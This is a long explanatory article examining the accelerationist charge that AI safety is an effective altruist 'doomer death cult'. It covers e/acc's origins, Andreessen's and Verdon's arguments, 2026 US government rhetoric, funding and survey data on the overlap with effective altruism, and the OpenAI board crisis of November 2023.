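# The claim that AI safety is an effective altruist "doomer death cult"

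## What accelerationists have said about AI safety since 2022

Since 2022, a group of technology enthusiasts who call themselves effective accelerationists have attacked the field of AI safety as an arm of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement, and as something close to a doomsday cult. The investor Marc Andreessen made the cult accusation at length in 2023. In September 2026, senior US officials attacked effective altruism by name. The phrase "doomer death cult" is a summary of this rhetoric, not a quotation from any one speaker, and the main speakers' claims vary considerably.

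### The groups in the quarrel

AI safety is research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including the loss of human control over them. According to *Tech Strikes Back*, a *New Atlantis* essay friendly to the accelerationists, it was a small field for decades. Its champions were effective altruists and the rationalist community, an internet movement that values logical thought and gathered around the forum LessWrong. ChatGPT's success in late 2022 brought the field to public attention. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. In May the Center for AI Safety published a statement, signed by leaders at OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, warning of a risk of extinction from AI.

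Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, dates its rise to the 2010s, when it won followers on campuses, among donors and online, and worked mainly on problems such as malaria and the treatment of farm animals. AI risk later became a major cause for only part of the movement, chiefly longtermists, who hold that protecting the long-term future is a key moral priority. Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, was EA's most prominent figure until his conviction for fraud damaged the movement's reputation.

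Effective accelerationism, or e/acc (pronounced "ee-ack"), began online in 2022. Its supporters want people to develop AI and other technology as fast as possible. They disparage people who think AI may cause human extinction or a comparable catastrophe as "doomers", and people who want to slow technology down as "decels", short for decelerationists. Fortune (2023) noted that they often aimed "decel" at people who would slow AI for the sake of human safety.

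### The launch in May 2022

In May 2022, the anonymous owner of a Twitter account called Beff Jezos, a play on the name of Amazon's founder, announced a movement called "effective accelerationism", describing it as a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". He later admitted that the announcement was a bit of a "shitpost". A second pseudonymous founder, Bayeslord, wrote the manifesto with him, and two more pseudonymous accounts signed an early newsletter.

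The name "effective accelerationism" (e/acc) is a play on "effective altruism" (EA). The New Atlantis calls it a jab at EA and lists AI safety and EA as two of e/acc's chief adversaries, "closely related" but separate. So e/acc paired the two from the start, months before ChatGPT. Its own goals were broader than AI. A blog post by Beff Jezos, which Lex Fridman later read aloud (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Guillaume Verdon*), set four: harness more energy, raise population and economic growth, create artificial general intelligence, and spread humanity beyond the earth.

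### Andreessen's two essays

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, brought these ideas to a far larger audience. He published his first essay on the subject on June 6, 2023, a week after the extinction statement. The essay was nearly 7,000 words long (*Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will 'eat the world,'* Guzman, 2023).

In *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) applies an old idea from economists about Prohibition to AI regulation. Sincere reformers, the "Baptists", wanted to ban alcohol because they thought it was ruining society, while bootleggers wanted the ban because they made a fortune from it. Andreessen casts people who fear an AI catastrophe as the Baptists and grants that most of them are sincere. His bootleggers are AI chief executives who would profit if regulation shut out startups and open-source competitors.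 He argues that the bootleggers usually win and that the result is regulatory capture, in which established companies shape the rules to protect themselves. His example is the banking reform of 2010, after which the biggest banks grew even bigger.

He thinks the idea that AI will decide to kill off humanity is a category error, because AI is code that people own and control, and it has no goals. He also calls the fear unscientific because those who hold it cannot name a falsifiable hypothesis. He finds their position so extreme that he questions their motives too. He says that some want credit for the importance of their own work, that others earn salaries as safety experts and are "paid to be doomers", and that "AI risk" has "developed into a cult".

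That passage is the closest early version of the accusation people now repeat. Andreessen opens it with a list of Californian cults that includes the Peoples Temple, Heaven's Gate and the Manson Family, and says that many cults are harmless but some slide into "violence and death". He then quotes a definition of millenarianism, the belief that a total transformation of society is coming, and inserts his own examples. The transformation is the arrival of AI, the dramatic events that might avert disaster are bans on AI and airstrikes on data centers, and the devout few are the "AI risk doomers". He concludes that they have all the hallmarks of an "apocalypse cult".

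The cult passage names Bankman-Fried as one of the cult's wealthy donors "until recently" and links to an article on what the collapse of FTX meant for AI safety research and effective altruism. The passage does not name effective altruism itself, but a reader who followed these subjects would have made the connection.

The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated a copy of Andreessen's essay, objected that calling people a cult does not answer whether AI will kill everyone. Jacobs does not believe that it will, which gives his objection some weight. He is a little hard on Andreessen, who offers two arguments before turning to motives, but the cult passage adds nothing to those arguments. Jacobs also pointed out that the proposal for airstrikes came from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran of the field and co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whom Jacobs considers about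 as extreme as AI's critics get. Andreessen treats Yudkowsky's proposal as something the whole group believes in.

Andreessen (2023) published the second essay, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, on October 16. It drops the word "cult" but makes a more serious moral charge. He writes that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and that deaths which a suppressed AI could have prevented are "a form of murder". His examples are car crashes, pandemics and wartime friendly fire. He doesn't estimate how many lives would be lost or weigh them against any chance that AI itself might kill people, presumably because he had dismissed that chance in June.

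Later in the manifesto, Andreessen lists enemies, which he says are bad ideas, not bad people. He describes a six-decade campaign "against technology and against life" and lists "existential risk" first among its names, which also include sustainability, tech ethics and the precautionary principle. He also names deceleration as an enemy, equating it with a wish, which he says is fashionable among elites, for "fewer people, less energy, and more suffering and death". The manifesto doesn't mention EA. Its closing list of "patron saints" begins with the accounts of Beff Jezos and Bayeslord.

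The manifesto therefore expresses both meanings of "death cult" without using the phrase. Its line about murder means that a group's beliefs would cause deaths, and its line about elites means that the group wants death.

### Forbes names Beff Jezos

In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and many accelerationists blamed EA. Two weeks later, on December 1, Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, a Canadian physicist who had worked on quantum computing at Google and was running an AI hardware startup, Extropic. *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* (Baker-White, 2023) opened by noting that Andreessen had called him a patron saint, Garry Tan of the startup incubator Y Combinator had called him "brother", and Elon Musk had praised his memes.

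Forbes said the disclosure was in the public interest because the account's influence was growing. Pirate Wires, a technology publication hostile to the decision, reported that Baker-White had settled on this reason with her editors, and asked why a man with an early-stage startup and 50,000 followers was powerful enough to expose. In the Fridman interview, Verdon said the journalists compared his voice in old talks with that on the anonymous account, searched securities filings, looked at his private Facebook page and contacted his investors, until he felt cornered and confirmed his identity himself.

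He objected partly to the method and partly to the loss of anonymity in general. He argued that an anonymous critic can challenge powerful people and have his ideas judged apart from his job and reputation, but that once they know his name, they know "where to apply pressure". That is a reasonable case for anonymity, but it fits poorly with his complaint that he was too minor to name, because in the same answer he said that many executives at AI companies cared what his community thought of their moves.

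### Verdon's argument, step by step

The interview with Fridman, published on December 29, 2023, is the fullest statement of the accelerationist case by the man who started the movement. His argument about AI safety is scattered through nearly three hours of conversation, which includes long stretches on black holes and quantum computers.

Verdon said that pessimism about technology was spreading in late 2021 and early 2022 because algorithms amplified it. He called this "doom mindset" destructive because it is "hyperstitious". A hyperstition is an idea that becomes more likely to come true because people believe it. In his view, people who expect the future to be worse stop working to improve it. He wanted to start a movement of "viral optimism" that would make a better future more likely in the same way.

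This argument is more plausible for stagnation than for extinction. A society that expects decline may well invest less and decline as a result. It is much harder to see how believing that AI could kill everyone would make that more likely, since people who believe it would normally try to prevent it. Verdon did not explain how this would happen, and the harm he described was mostly lost growth.

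Verdon argues from his reading of thermodynamics that systems that capture and use more energy are more likely to persist, and that civilization must "grow or die". On this view, a slowdown is never a neutral precaution. He called fear a "civilization killer".

Fridman asked Verdon for his p(doom), a person's estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Verdon refused to give one. He said a proper estimate would have to cover every possible future, but human brains evolved to dwell on the frightening ones, and the world is too chaotic for anyone to forecast in such detail. He said he asks doomers to lay out the chain of events that ends in catastrophe, with a probability for each link, and usually finds a link that is physically impossible or very unlikely. That is a fair request, but a minute earlier he had said that his own leading existential risk, the concentration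 of AI in the hands of a few companies and the government, had "a much higher likelihood" than the doomers' scenarios. It is not obvious why his objection about chaos wouldn't also apply to that estimate.

That fear of concentrated power leads to his main charge, that safety is "the perfect cover for centralization of power". He argued that no amount of control can ever be enough, because someone can always ask for another decimal place of safety after 99.99 percent, and that the demands end in total surveillance. He claimed that some AI safety proponents had already proposed a "global panopticon". He also thought that large companies would write any heavy regulation to suit themselves, as Andreessen's bootlegger argument holds. His wording on corruption was more careful than the slogan: "I'm not saying it's corrupted now, but it could be down the line."

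He said that people "trying to do good from first principles is good", but he objected to what effective altruists measure. He said they add up pleasure and suffering, and that a society that maximized pleasant feelings might end up wired to its entertainments, leading to "decay and death" in the long run. E/acc would instead measure progress by energy use, which he thinks nobody can game. He said the EA community had seemed "very healthy" in its early days, but its members then formed organizations, directed money and gained influence over government and AI companies, including OpenAI's board. In his view, EA became "the perfect cover to acquire tons of power, and capital", and power sometimes corrupts people.

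He used the words "perfect cover" twice, once for something he predicted would happen with AI safety and once for something he believed had already happened with EA, with the OpenAI board as his main example. He did not accuse anyone of wanting people to die in either case. He also used a broader insult, the "decel mind virus complex", for a family of ideologies that favor slowing down.

### What the founders say they support

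Both founders deny that they oppose making AI safe. The New Atlantis reports that they have repeatedly backed efforts to align AI with human welfare, and quotes Bayeslord asking people to stop claiming otherwise: "we think reliability engineering is valuable work." He added that he wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

Verdon used the same term, reliability engineering, in the Fridman interview. In his market-based version, whoever deploys an AI system should be liable for what it does, so customers will avoid unreliable products, and independent auditors will appear because buyers want proof. This leaves out the harm that safety researchers worry about most, a catastrophe that kills everyone, since there would be no one left to sue. When Fridman read him a proposal by Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others that governments and companies spend a third of their AI research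 budgets on safety, Verdon called the figure arbitrary. Asked directly how much AI safety mattered to him, he said he thought he would be a proponent "if there was no one working on it", which is a weaker endorsement than Bayeslord's.

The tone has since hardened. Clarke's undated essay *Why E/Acc Feels Psychopathic*, written after Verdon's unmasking, quotes posts by Verdon and Andreessen about a residency that paid people to make videos about the dangers of AI. Verdon called the project "evil" and said the mass anxiety it caused would be more dangerous than AI products. Andreessen called the inner circle of doomerism "a Berkeley lifestyle grift" that runs on "unaccountable dark money", and said young people outside that circle believe the propaganda and ruin their lives. Neither post mentions EA. Clarke says he would side with the accelerationists if he had to choose, but he finds their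 indifference to the downsides unnerving.

### September 2026

By the fall of 2026 the accusation had reached government. In early September several prominent figures in AI called for slower development, and Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic with a public warning that reached a huge audience. President Trump responded on September 14 with a series of posts on Truth Social. Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, reports that he called the warnings part of a "sick conspiracy", accused Democrats of stoking the panic, and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. The same day he phoned in to an interview with Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at the All In Summit, a technology conference in Los Angeles, and told the audience that the fear of an AI takeover was a "hoax". Trump does not mention effective altruism in any of the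 remarks Basu quotes.

Scribner reports that Trump's Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X that week. Mathur (2026) recounts in *P(doom)* that on September 16 an account with links to the department followed with a picture of Trump, fist raised, over the Pentagon, captioned with a declaration that the United States "will NEVER be an effective altruist country". Emil Michael, an under secretary at the department, told Fox News that the push for AI safety came from "a deep-rooted ideology that is pretty dystopian". Scribner presents the remark as being about both EA and AI safety, though the quoted words mention neither.

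David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the administration's former AI czar, says that a well-funded network he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" is pressing for regulation. Scribner reports that he counts organizations with links to EA as part of it, and according to Basu he also includes former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts suggested that the September warnings were a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season and to the growing threat from open-source AI.

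The AI researcher Ben Goertzel offered a narrower version on September 15. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026) argued that Coxon had been a doomer before he joined OpenAI or Anthropic, rather than an ordinary programmer who became frightened by his work, and that an EA network experienced in handling the press had helped him time his exit. Goertzel granted that Coxon's fear seemed heartfelt. Most campaigns consist of organized publicity for a sincere belief, so even if Goertzel's facts are right, they do not show that the alarm was false.

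That week, Torres (2026) called EA "a dangerous cult" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, repeating the title of an essay from December 2025. Émile Torres is a philosopher and long-standing critic of EA who does not support e/acc.

### Three different claims

People who use this rhetoric tend to combine accusations that need different evidence. One is that AI safety is the same thing as effective altruism. Accelerationists were not alone in equating the two. *Effective obfuscation*, an essay in the newsletter Citation Needed that is unsympathetic to e/acc, observed that "effective altruists" had become a synonym for AI safety advocates, and distinguished them from researchers who had spent years on responsible machine learning. Whether the two are the same depends on who works in AI safety, what they believe and who pays them.

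Accelerationists have also claimed that AI safety is a cover for seeking power, but their versions vary widely in how much they allege. Andreessen thinks mostly sincere people are serving self-interested companies. Verdon, in 2023, thought the cause could become corrupt. Sacks says a coordinated operation is already under way. Proving Andreessen's claim would not prove Sacks's, and the conduct of safety advocates who have held real power is better evidence than guesses about their motives.

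The "death cult" charge combines two accusations, that a group is a cult and that its beliefs would cause deaths. The first depends on how the group's members live and how they treat dissent, and a group can be a cult and still be right about AI. The second depends on how many deaths slower AI development would cause and how likely the feared catastrophe is.

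## What surveys and funding records show about the overlap with effective altruism

Considerable evidence supports the claim that AI safety is effective altruism under another name. Effective altruists and rationalists championed the field when few others took an interest, and one EA-linked funder still provides most of its charitable money. The claim is weaker for AI researchers than for funders, and weaker still for the general public.

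### Who pays for AI safety

The biggest funder by far is Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. It grew out of a partnership between the charity evaluator GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who still provide most of its money. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a digest that a small grantmaking platform publishes for people seeking grants, gives these estimates as of November 1:

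| Funder | Donated in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | $1 billion |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |
| Seven smaller funders | about $32 million | about $138 million |

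Coefficient accounts for about 72 percent of the listed money in 2025 and 54 percent in 2026. Both figures are rough. The $409 million counted for 2025 combines $324 million from Coefficient's AI fund with $85 million from its fund for global catastrophic risks generally. With the AI fund alone, the 2025 share would be 67 percent. The $1 billion for 2026 also covers all catastrophic risks. Some money may appear in two rows, because some of these funders give to each other. But Coefficient's public database leaves out some very large grants, including $160 million to the organization Resolution.

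The table also leaves out government programs and what AI companies pay their own safety staff, so Coefficient's share of all spending on AI safety must be lower. But the field depends on Moskovitz more than Coefficient's row shows, because he is also paying $29 million of the roughly $63 million that the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended in its main 2026 round. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is paying the rest.

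This money affects who enters the field. In 2025 Coefficient gave $25.6 million to BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, and in September 2026 it turned over to BlueDot its grant program for people changing careers. A newcomer's course, first grant and first employer could easily all depend on Coefficient. Coefficient also still invites applications for events on effective altruism.

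The fall from 72 to 54 percent is partly due to the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. Manifund noted that the foundation had still not published a list of the AI grants it described in June, so its $250 million is more of a forecast than a record of grants made.

### OpenAI and Anthropic

EA-linked money also went to AI companies. According to Scribner, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a reported $30 million in 2017, when OpenAI was a small nonprofit lab. He also cites Time magazine, which found that Anthropic's early staff and funders had deep EA ties, though neither its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nor its president, Daniela Amodei, has identified as an effective altruist.

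The Amodeis' position on the label should count only as weak evidence, because people can share most of a movement's ideas and avoid its name, and after the collapse of FTX they had an obvious reason to. The early ties are stronger evidence, and they give the accusers some support.

EA donors and members helped two of the leading AI companies get started. Accelerationists describe EA as a movement that wants to stop AI, but this record is hard to reconcile with a settled plan to prevent AI from being built. One can still criticize it as reckless or naive, or as a sign that safety-minded people enjoy building powerful systems as much as anyone else does.

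### The same overlap gives two different proportions

The claim that many AI safety researchers are effective altruists is different from the claim that many effective altruists work on AI safety. Coefficient's 2025 funding figures can illustrate the difference, with Coefficient as a proxy for effective altruism, because money is easier to count than people.

The overlap is the $409 million that Coefficient gave to AI safety, which is 72 percent of the roughly $566 million given by all the listed funders. Coefficient directed more than $1 billion to all its causes that year, so at most 41 percent of its money went to AI safety. Similarly, 43 of the 119 people who work on its grants, or 36 percent, are on teams focused on AI.

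Likewise, even if three-quarters of safety researchers were effective altruists, they could be a small minority of the movement, which also includes people who give to malaria charities or campaign against factory farming. The two groups would be identical only if all safety researchers were effective altruists and vice versa.

EA's own surveys show that the movement supports several causes and has been shifting toward AI. *EA survey 2024 cause prioritization* reports that global health and poverty clearly led in 2015. *EA survey cause prioritization* shows that by 2022 global poverty and AI risk were rated highest, closely followed by biosecurity. Support for work on AI risk has risen steadily since the survey first included it, and between 2022 and 2024 animal welfare was the only other cause to gain support.

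Many effective altruists still support causes other than AI safety. Rethink Priorities' *Which cause areas do Effective Altruism community members prioritize?* reports that, for every cause listed in the 2024 survey, at least half of respondents thought it should receive significant resources or more. Mental health came last, but 19 percent still considered it a top or near-top priority. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, from a separate project, described its sample of effective altruists as lukewarm about longtermism, based partly on their responses to the statement that longtermist causes should be the movement's main focus. Calling EA an AI safety movement is therefore more accurate than it was ten years ago, but still wrong about a large part of its members.

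### What AI researchers think

Concern about AI catastrophe does not seem to be confined to EA. In 2023 Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts wrote to around 20,000 people who had published at six leading AI venues, and 2,778 responded, a rate of 15 percent. The median respondent gave a 5 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power.

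Views varied widely around that median. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) compared chatbots' estimates with researchers' 1,321 answers to the most general version of the question. The researchers' mean was 16.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of their answers ran from 0 to 70 percent.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that AI Impacts, which ran the survey, had received money from Effective Altruism Funds and other EA backers, and that some researchers suspected the movement had influenced the framing of the questions. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace replies that funding for this kind of work is easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone, and that much of the money goes to paying respondents to reduce bias. This only partly answers the concern, because a researcher can slant a question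 without meaning to please a funder.

Her data on who responded are much more convincing. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. Only about 10 percent of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. Grace also looked separately at people who had thought about the subject "a little" or "very little", some of whom could not remember thinking about it at all. Their median was also 5 percent. An EA network is very unlikely to have recruited people who had barely considered the question. Their inexperience does make their estimates less useful as forecasts, and Grace says readers should treat the numbers as rough.

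A survey by University College London appears to contradict hers. Its researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and coded 3,718 responses by hand. Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that only about 3 percent named existential risk. Malicious use came first with 10.6 percent, followed by misuse and misinformation, while another 4 percent named the alignment and control of AI. AI Impacts, which has an interest in defending its own rival survey, puts the London survey's response rate at 4 percent.

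The two results are compatible, because someone who sees a 5 percent chance of extinction may still worry most about misinformation, which is already here. Together, they indicate that most people in the profession think catastrophe is possible, but few treat it as the main problem. This undercuts both the claim that only a sect believes in the danger and the suggestion by some safety advocates that the whole profession shares their alarm.

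Smaller, more recent studies had similar results. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts, and 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, though the sample included some AI safety researchers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 272 experts to pick the three areas of AI risk that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. Only 26.8 percent picked the most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks. The centralization of power came second with 23.5 percent, so these experts also commonly worry about the danger that Verdon ranks first.

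*Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" (people with strong records of prediction), which ran from May 19 to June 10. The median expert saw a 2 percent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2100 if AI progress is slow up to 2030, and a 10 percent chance if it is rapid. The institute also asked about a much smaller disaster, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. The median expert gave this a 62 percent chance, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent.

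Opinion on policy has moved too. In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported on a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned wanted to slow or stop frontier AI development.

### Concern outside the movement

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, published in 2023, put that risk in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who were working on neural networks decades before effective altruism existed. They could have taken the idea from effective altruists later, and the center itself belongs to the AI safety field. But membership in a movement cannot plausibly explain their scientific judgment.

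In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that once AI automates AI research, progress could outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the means to deliberately slow that research, a more modest request than a pause. The signers include John Schulman of Thinking Machines, OpenAI chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. Given Anthropic's history, some signers are probably effective altruists, but they work at competing companies and their careers depend on building the technology.

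The public is much larger than any of these groups, so very few of the Americans who worry about AI can be effective altruists. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (AP-NORC, October 2026) reports that 64 percent of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, while only 8 percent thought AI was developing too slowly. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (Our World in Data, November 2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73 percent were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) covers another September poll with a similar result.

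People who want AI to slow down don't all fear extinction, and some may be worried about their jobs instead. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it, and that they were optimistic about scientific advances and concerned about jobs.

Polls also can't show where a concern came from. Sacks would say that what he calls the "Doomer Industrial Complex" paid for it, and a well-funded campaign could have spread an idea from a small network to millions of people. People can be persuaded on this subject, even in a single evening. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the median estimate of the risk among 89 people who attended an event at Harvard University in March rose from 50 to 70 percent. They had chosen to attend and were unusually worried to begin with, so the size of the shift may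 not carry over to other audiences.

The Quinnipiac and Express Tribune polls also came in the same month as Coxon's resignation and the chief executives' calls for a slowdown, and heavy news coverage presumably raised the numbers. So although a poll can refute the claim that only effective altruists are worried, it cannot show that the public reached its view independently. That doesn't make the concern fake, since most people learn about most dangers from someone trying to warn them.

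### The regulatory capture argument

The best version of the argument that AI safety is a cover for power works even if the danger is real and the funders are sincere. If a government responds to the danger by requiring a license to train powerful models, a company with a large legal department can absorb the cost, but a startup or a group that releases open models may not be able to. The officials who write the rules will need expert advice, and many of the experts will work for the leading companies or for nonprofits that depend on Coefficient. Few of them will have a reason to speak up for a competitor that doesn't exist yet. A few licensed companies could then control the most powerful technology in the world, even though everyone involved believed they had acted responsibly.

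Some of the evidence fits the idea of corporate capture. When AI chief executives called for slower development in September 2026, companies that were already ahead stood to gain from a rule that held everyone in place. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* reported that experts questioned the case for a slowdown and that China called the idea a "Cold War tactic". The OpenAI Foundation's growth as a funder should also worry anyone concerned about capture, because the value of its stake depends on OpenAI's success and Manifund's estimate for 2026 would make it the second-largest funder on the list. But this is a problem of corporate influence, and it would exist without effective altruism.

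The reply to this argument is that capture depends on the rules. Licensing every developer would favor large companies, while rules that apply only to the largest developers would burden the companies accused of seeking capture. According to Manifund, Tallinn's priorities for the Survival and Flourishing Fund include speed limits, liability laws, veto committees, off-switches and certification for data centers. A speed limit would slow the fastest company the most, while certification could well be harder on newcomers. The risk of capture is therefore a good reason to examine who would gain from each proposal, but not to reject them all.

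A profit motive also doesn't show whether the danger exists. The bootleggers in Andreessen's analogy made money from Prohibition whether or not alcohol was ruining society, and an AI company can profit from a true warning.

The funding records are good evidence of influence. Coefficient pays for much of the field's research and training and also funds work on AI policy, and it would be strange if hundreds of millions of dollars a year had no effect on what lawmakers hear. Critics are entitled to ask whether one couple's money should matter so much. But donors to any cause, including malaria charities, are trying to buy influence.

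Evidence of insincerity might instead be funders privately dismissing the risks they warn about in public, or grants that reliably favored companies in which the funders held shares. A policy Coefficient announced on October 22, 2026 addresses the second possibility. By default, it and Good Ventures will donate all their equity in the for-profit AI and biosecurity companies they invest in to the Against Malaria Foundation, so that their funding of AI policy stays independent of any financial interest in the companies affected. According to the foundation, Coefficient plans to invest hundreds of millions of dollars in this way by the end of 2027, though the future value of the equity is uncertain.

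Adopting the policy amounts to conceding that the conflict of interest was worth worrying about. It would also be expensive for people who were using safety as a cover for profit. But the policy is new, applies only by default, and does not bind the field's other donors or AI company employees who hold shares. Some funders may also want power more than money, and neither the policy nor financial records can rule that out.

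## The OpenAI board crisis of November 2023 as a test case

Accelerationists often cite OpenAI's board crisis to show what effective altruists do with power. In November 2023, the company's nonprofit board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, and took him back within a week. Accelerationists believed that directors loyal to effective altruism had been willing to wreck the leading AI company to slow AI down. The board said it could not trust Altman. This dispute is easier to settle than most in the quarrel over AI safety, because many of the people involved later testified under oath in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI.

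### Five days in November

On November 16, four directors signed the document that removed Altman, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). They were Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley, Adam D'Angelo and OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever. OpenAI announced the decision on Friday, November 17, and said that Altman had been "not consistently candid in his communications with the board". Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive. The directors also removed OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, from the board.

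On Sunday the board repeated that Altman's lack of transparency had kept it from supervising the company. Overnight it replaced Murati, who wanted Altman back, with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. More than 750 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft. Murati signed first, and Sutskever had signed by Monday morning. By November 22 Altman had a deal to return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of Salesforce, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, joined him.

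Within hours of the firing, accelerationists were blaming "doomers". Dodds's article for The Independent, *Inside the political split between AI designers that could decide our future*, quotes a post that the AI entrepreneur Christian Lewis wrote on the Friday evening: "We really are at war now. This is the doomer terrorist opening salvo." A Musk fan account wrote "The doomers won", and Andreessen posted "E/Acc!" Verdon wrote that "no one will trust doomers ever again", and the following month he told the Lex Fridman Podcast that "we almost lost OpenAI to this ideology". On that Friday the public had only one vague sentence from the board to go on, so the early posts show what accelerationists already expected of EA and very little about the board. Dodds notes that people outside e/acc also saw the firing as an attempt to slow AI.

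### The directors and their ties to EA

Accelerationists are right that Toner and McCauley had substantial ties to EA. Toner had worked for Open Philanthropy, the EA-linked funder that gave OpenAI a grant in 2017. She joined OpenAI's board in 2021, after Open Philanthropy's co-founder Holden Karnofsky left it. McCauley, a technology entrepreneur and a director since 2018, had also served on the British board of Effective Ventures, the charity that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism.

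D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora, had no comparable role. He knew EA's largest donor, Dustin Moskovitz, through serving on the board of Asana, the software company Moskovitz ran, but that is weak evidence that he believed in EA. Sutskever worried a great deal about AI risk but has no known affiliation with the movement.

Altman and Brockman held the other two seats. Removing Altman against their wishes required four of the six votes, and only two directors had clear EA ties.

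Neither of those two began it. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that it started when Sutskever came to her with serious concerns. Sutskever's testimony of October 2025 supports this. In the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*, he says he had considered Altman's removal for at least a year and was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". Several directors left in 2023, which met that condition. One or more of the independent directors, most likely D'Angelo, then asked him for screenshots.

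Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo that accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" and of setting executives against one another. Most or all of its screenshots came from Murati. He sent the memo to Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo by disappearing email because he worried that it would leak. He kept it from Altman because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions go away if he learned of them. When a lawyer later asked him what action he had thought appropriate, he answered "Termination."

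Sutskever and Murati, who did the most to start the process, were not known effective altruists. But Sutskever could not have succeeded without Toner and McCauley, and a board with two different people in their seats might well have kept Altman.

### What each explanation predicts

If EA directed the firing to slow AI, one would expect the EA-linked directors to have started it, the internal documents to focus on catastrophe or the speed of development, and the board to have arranged for a successor who would slow it down. If the directors had simply stopped trusting Altman, one would expect complaints about particular things he said, from people who worked closely with him, whatever they thought of EA. One would also expect those people to stand by their complaints under oath years later, even when doing so didn't benefit them.

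Toner first explained the firing in December 2023, when she told the Wall Street Journal that it was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety (Fortune, 2023). She was not under oath, and after a week of being called a zealot she had a strong motive to deny that safety was the cause. A person familiar with the board's thinking similarly told Dodds that existential risk had played little role and that the main worry was that Altman was centralizing power and escaping oversight.

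The new board had hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. In March 2024, OpenAI published a summary of the findings that attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust. OpenAI said the decision did not arise from concerns about product safety or the pace of development, and that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. This contradicts the accelerationists' explanation, but OpenAI was summarizing a review of its own affairs and had customers to reassure about safety. Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor and Summers, who oversaw the review, but that he could not judge the review's integrity. Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director whom Musk's lawyers also represented, testified that the firm had not told the public what really happened.

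In May 2024 Toner gave a longer account on a podcast. That month she and McCauley also argued in the Economist that no AI company could be trusted to regulate itself (Fortune, 2024). Neither statement was made under oath. The Economist article confirms that both women cared about the dangers of AI, but nobody had disputed that.

### Testimony under oath

Sutskever's deposition on October 1, 2025 is the most useful document in the case. He still had a financial stake in OpenAI, which had grown in value since he left, and he thought OpenAI was probably paying his lawyers. Both gave him a reason to play down his complaints about Altman, yet he confirmed that the memo had stated his view.

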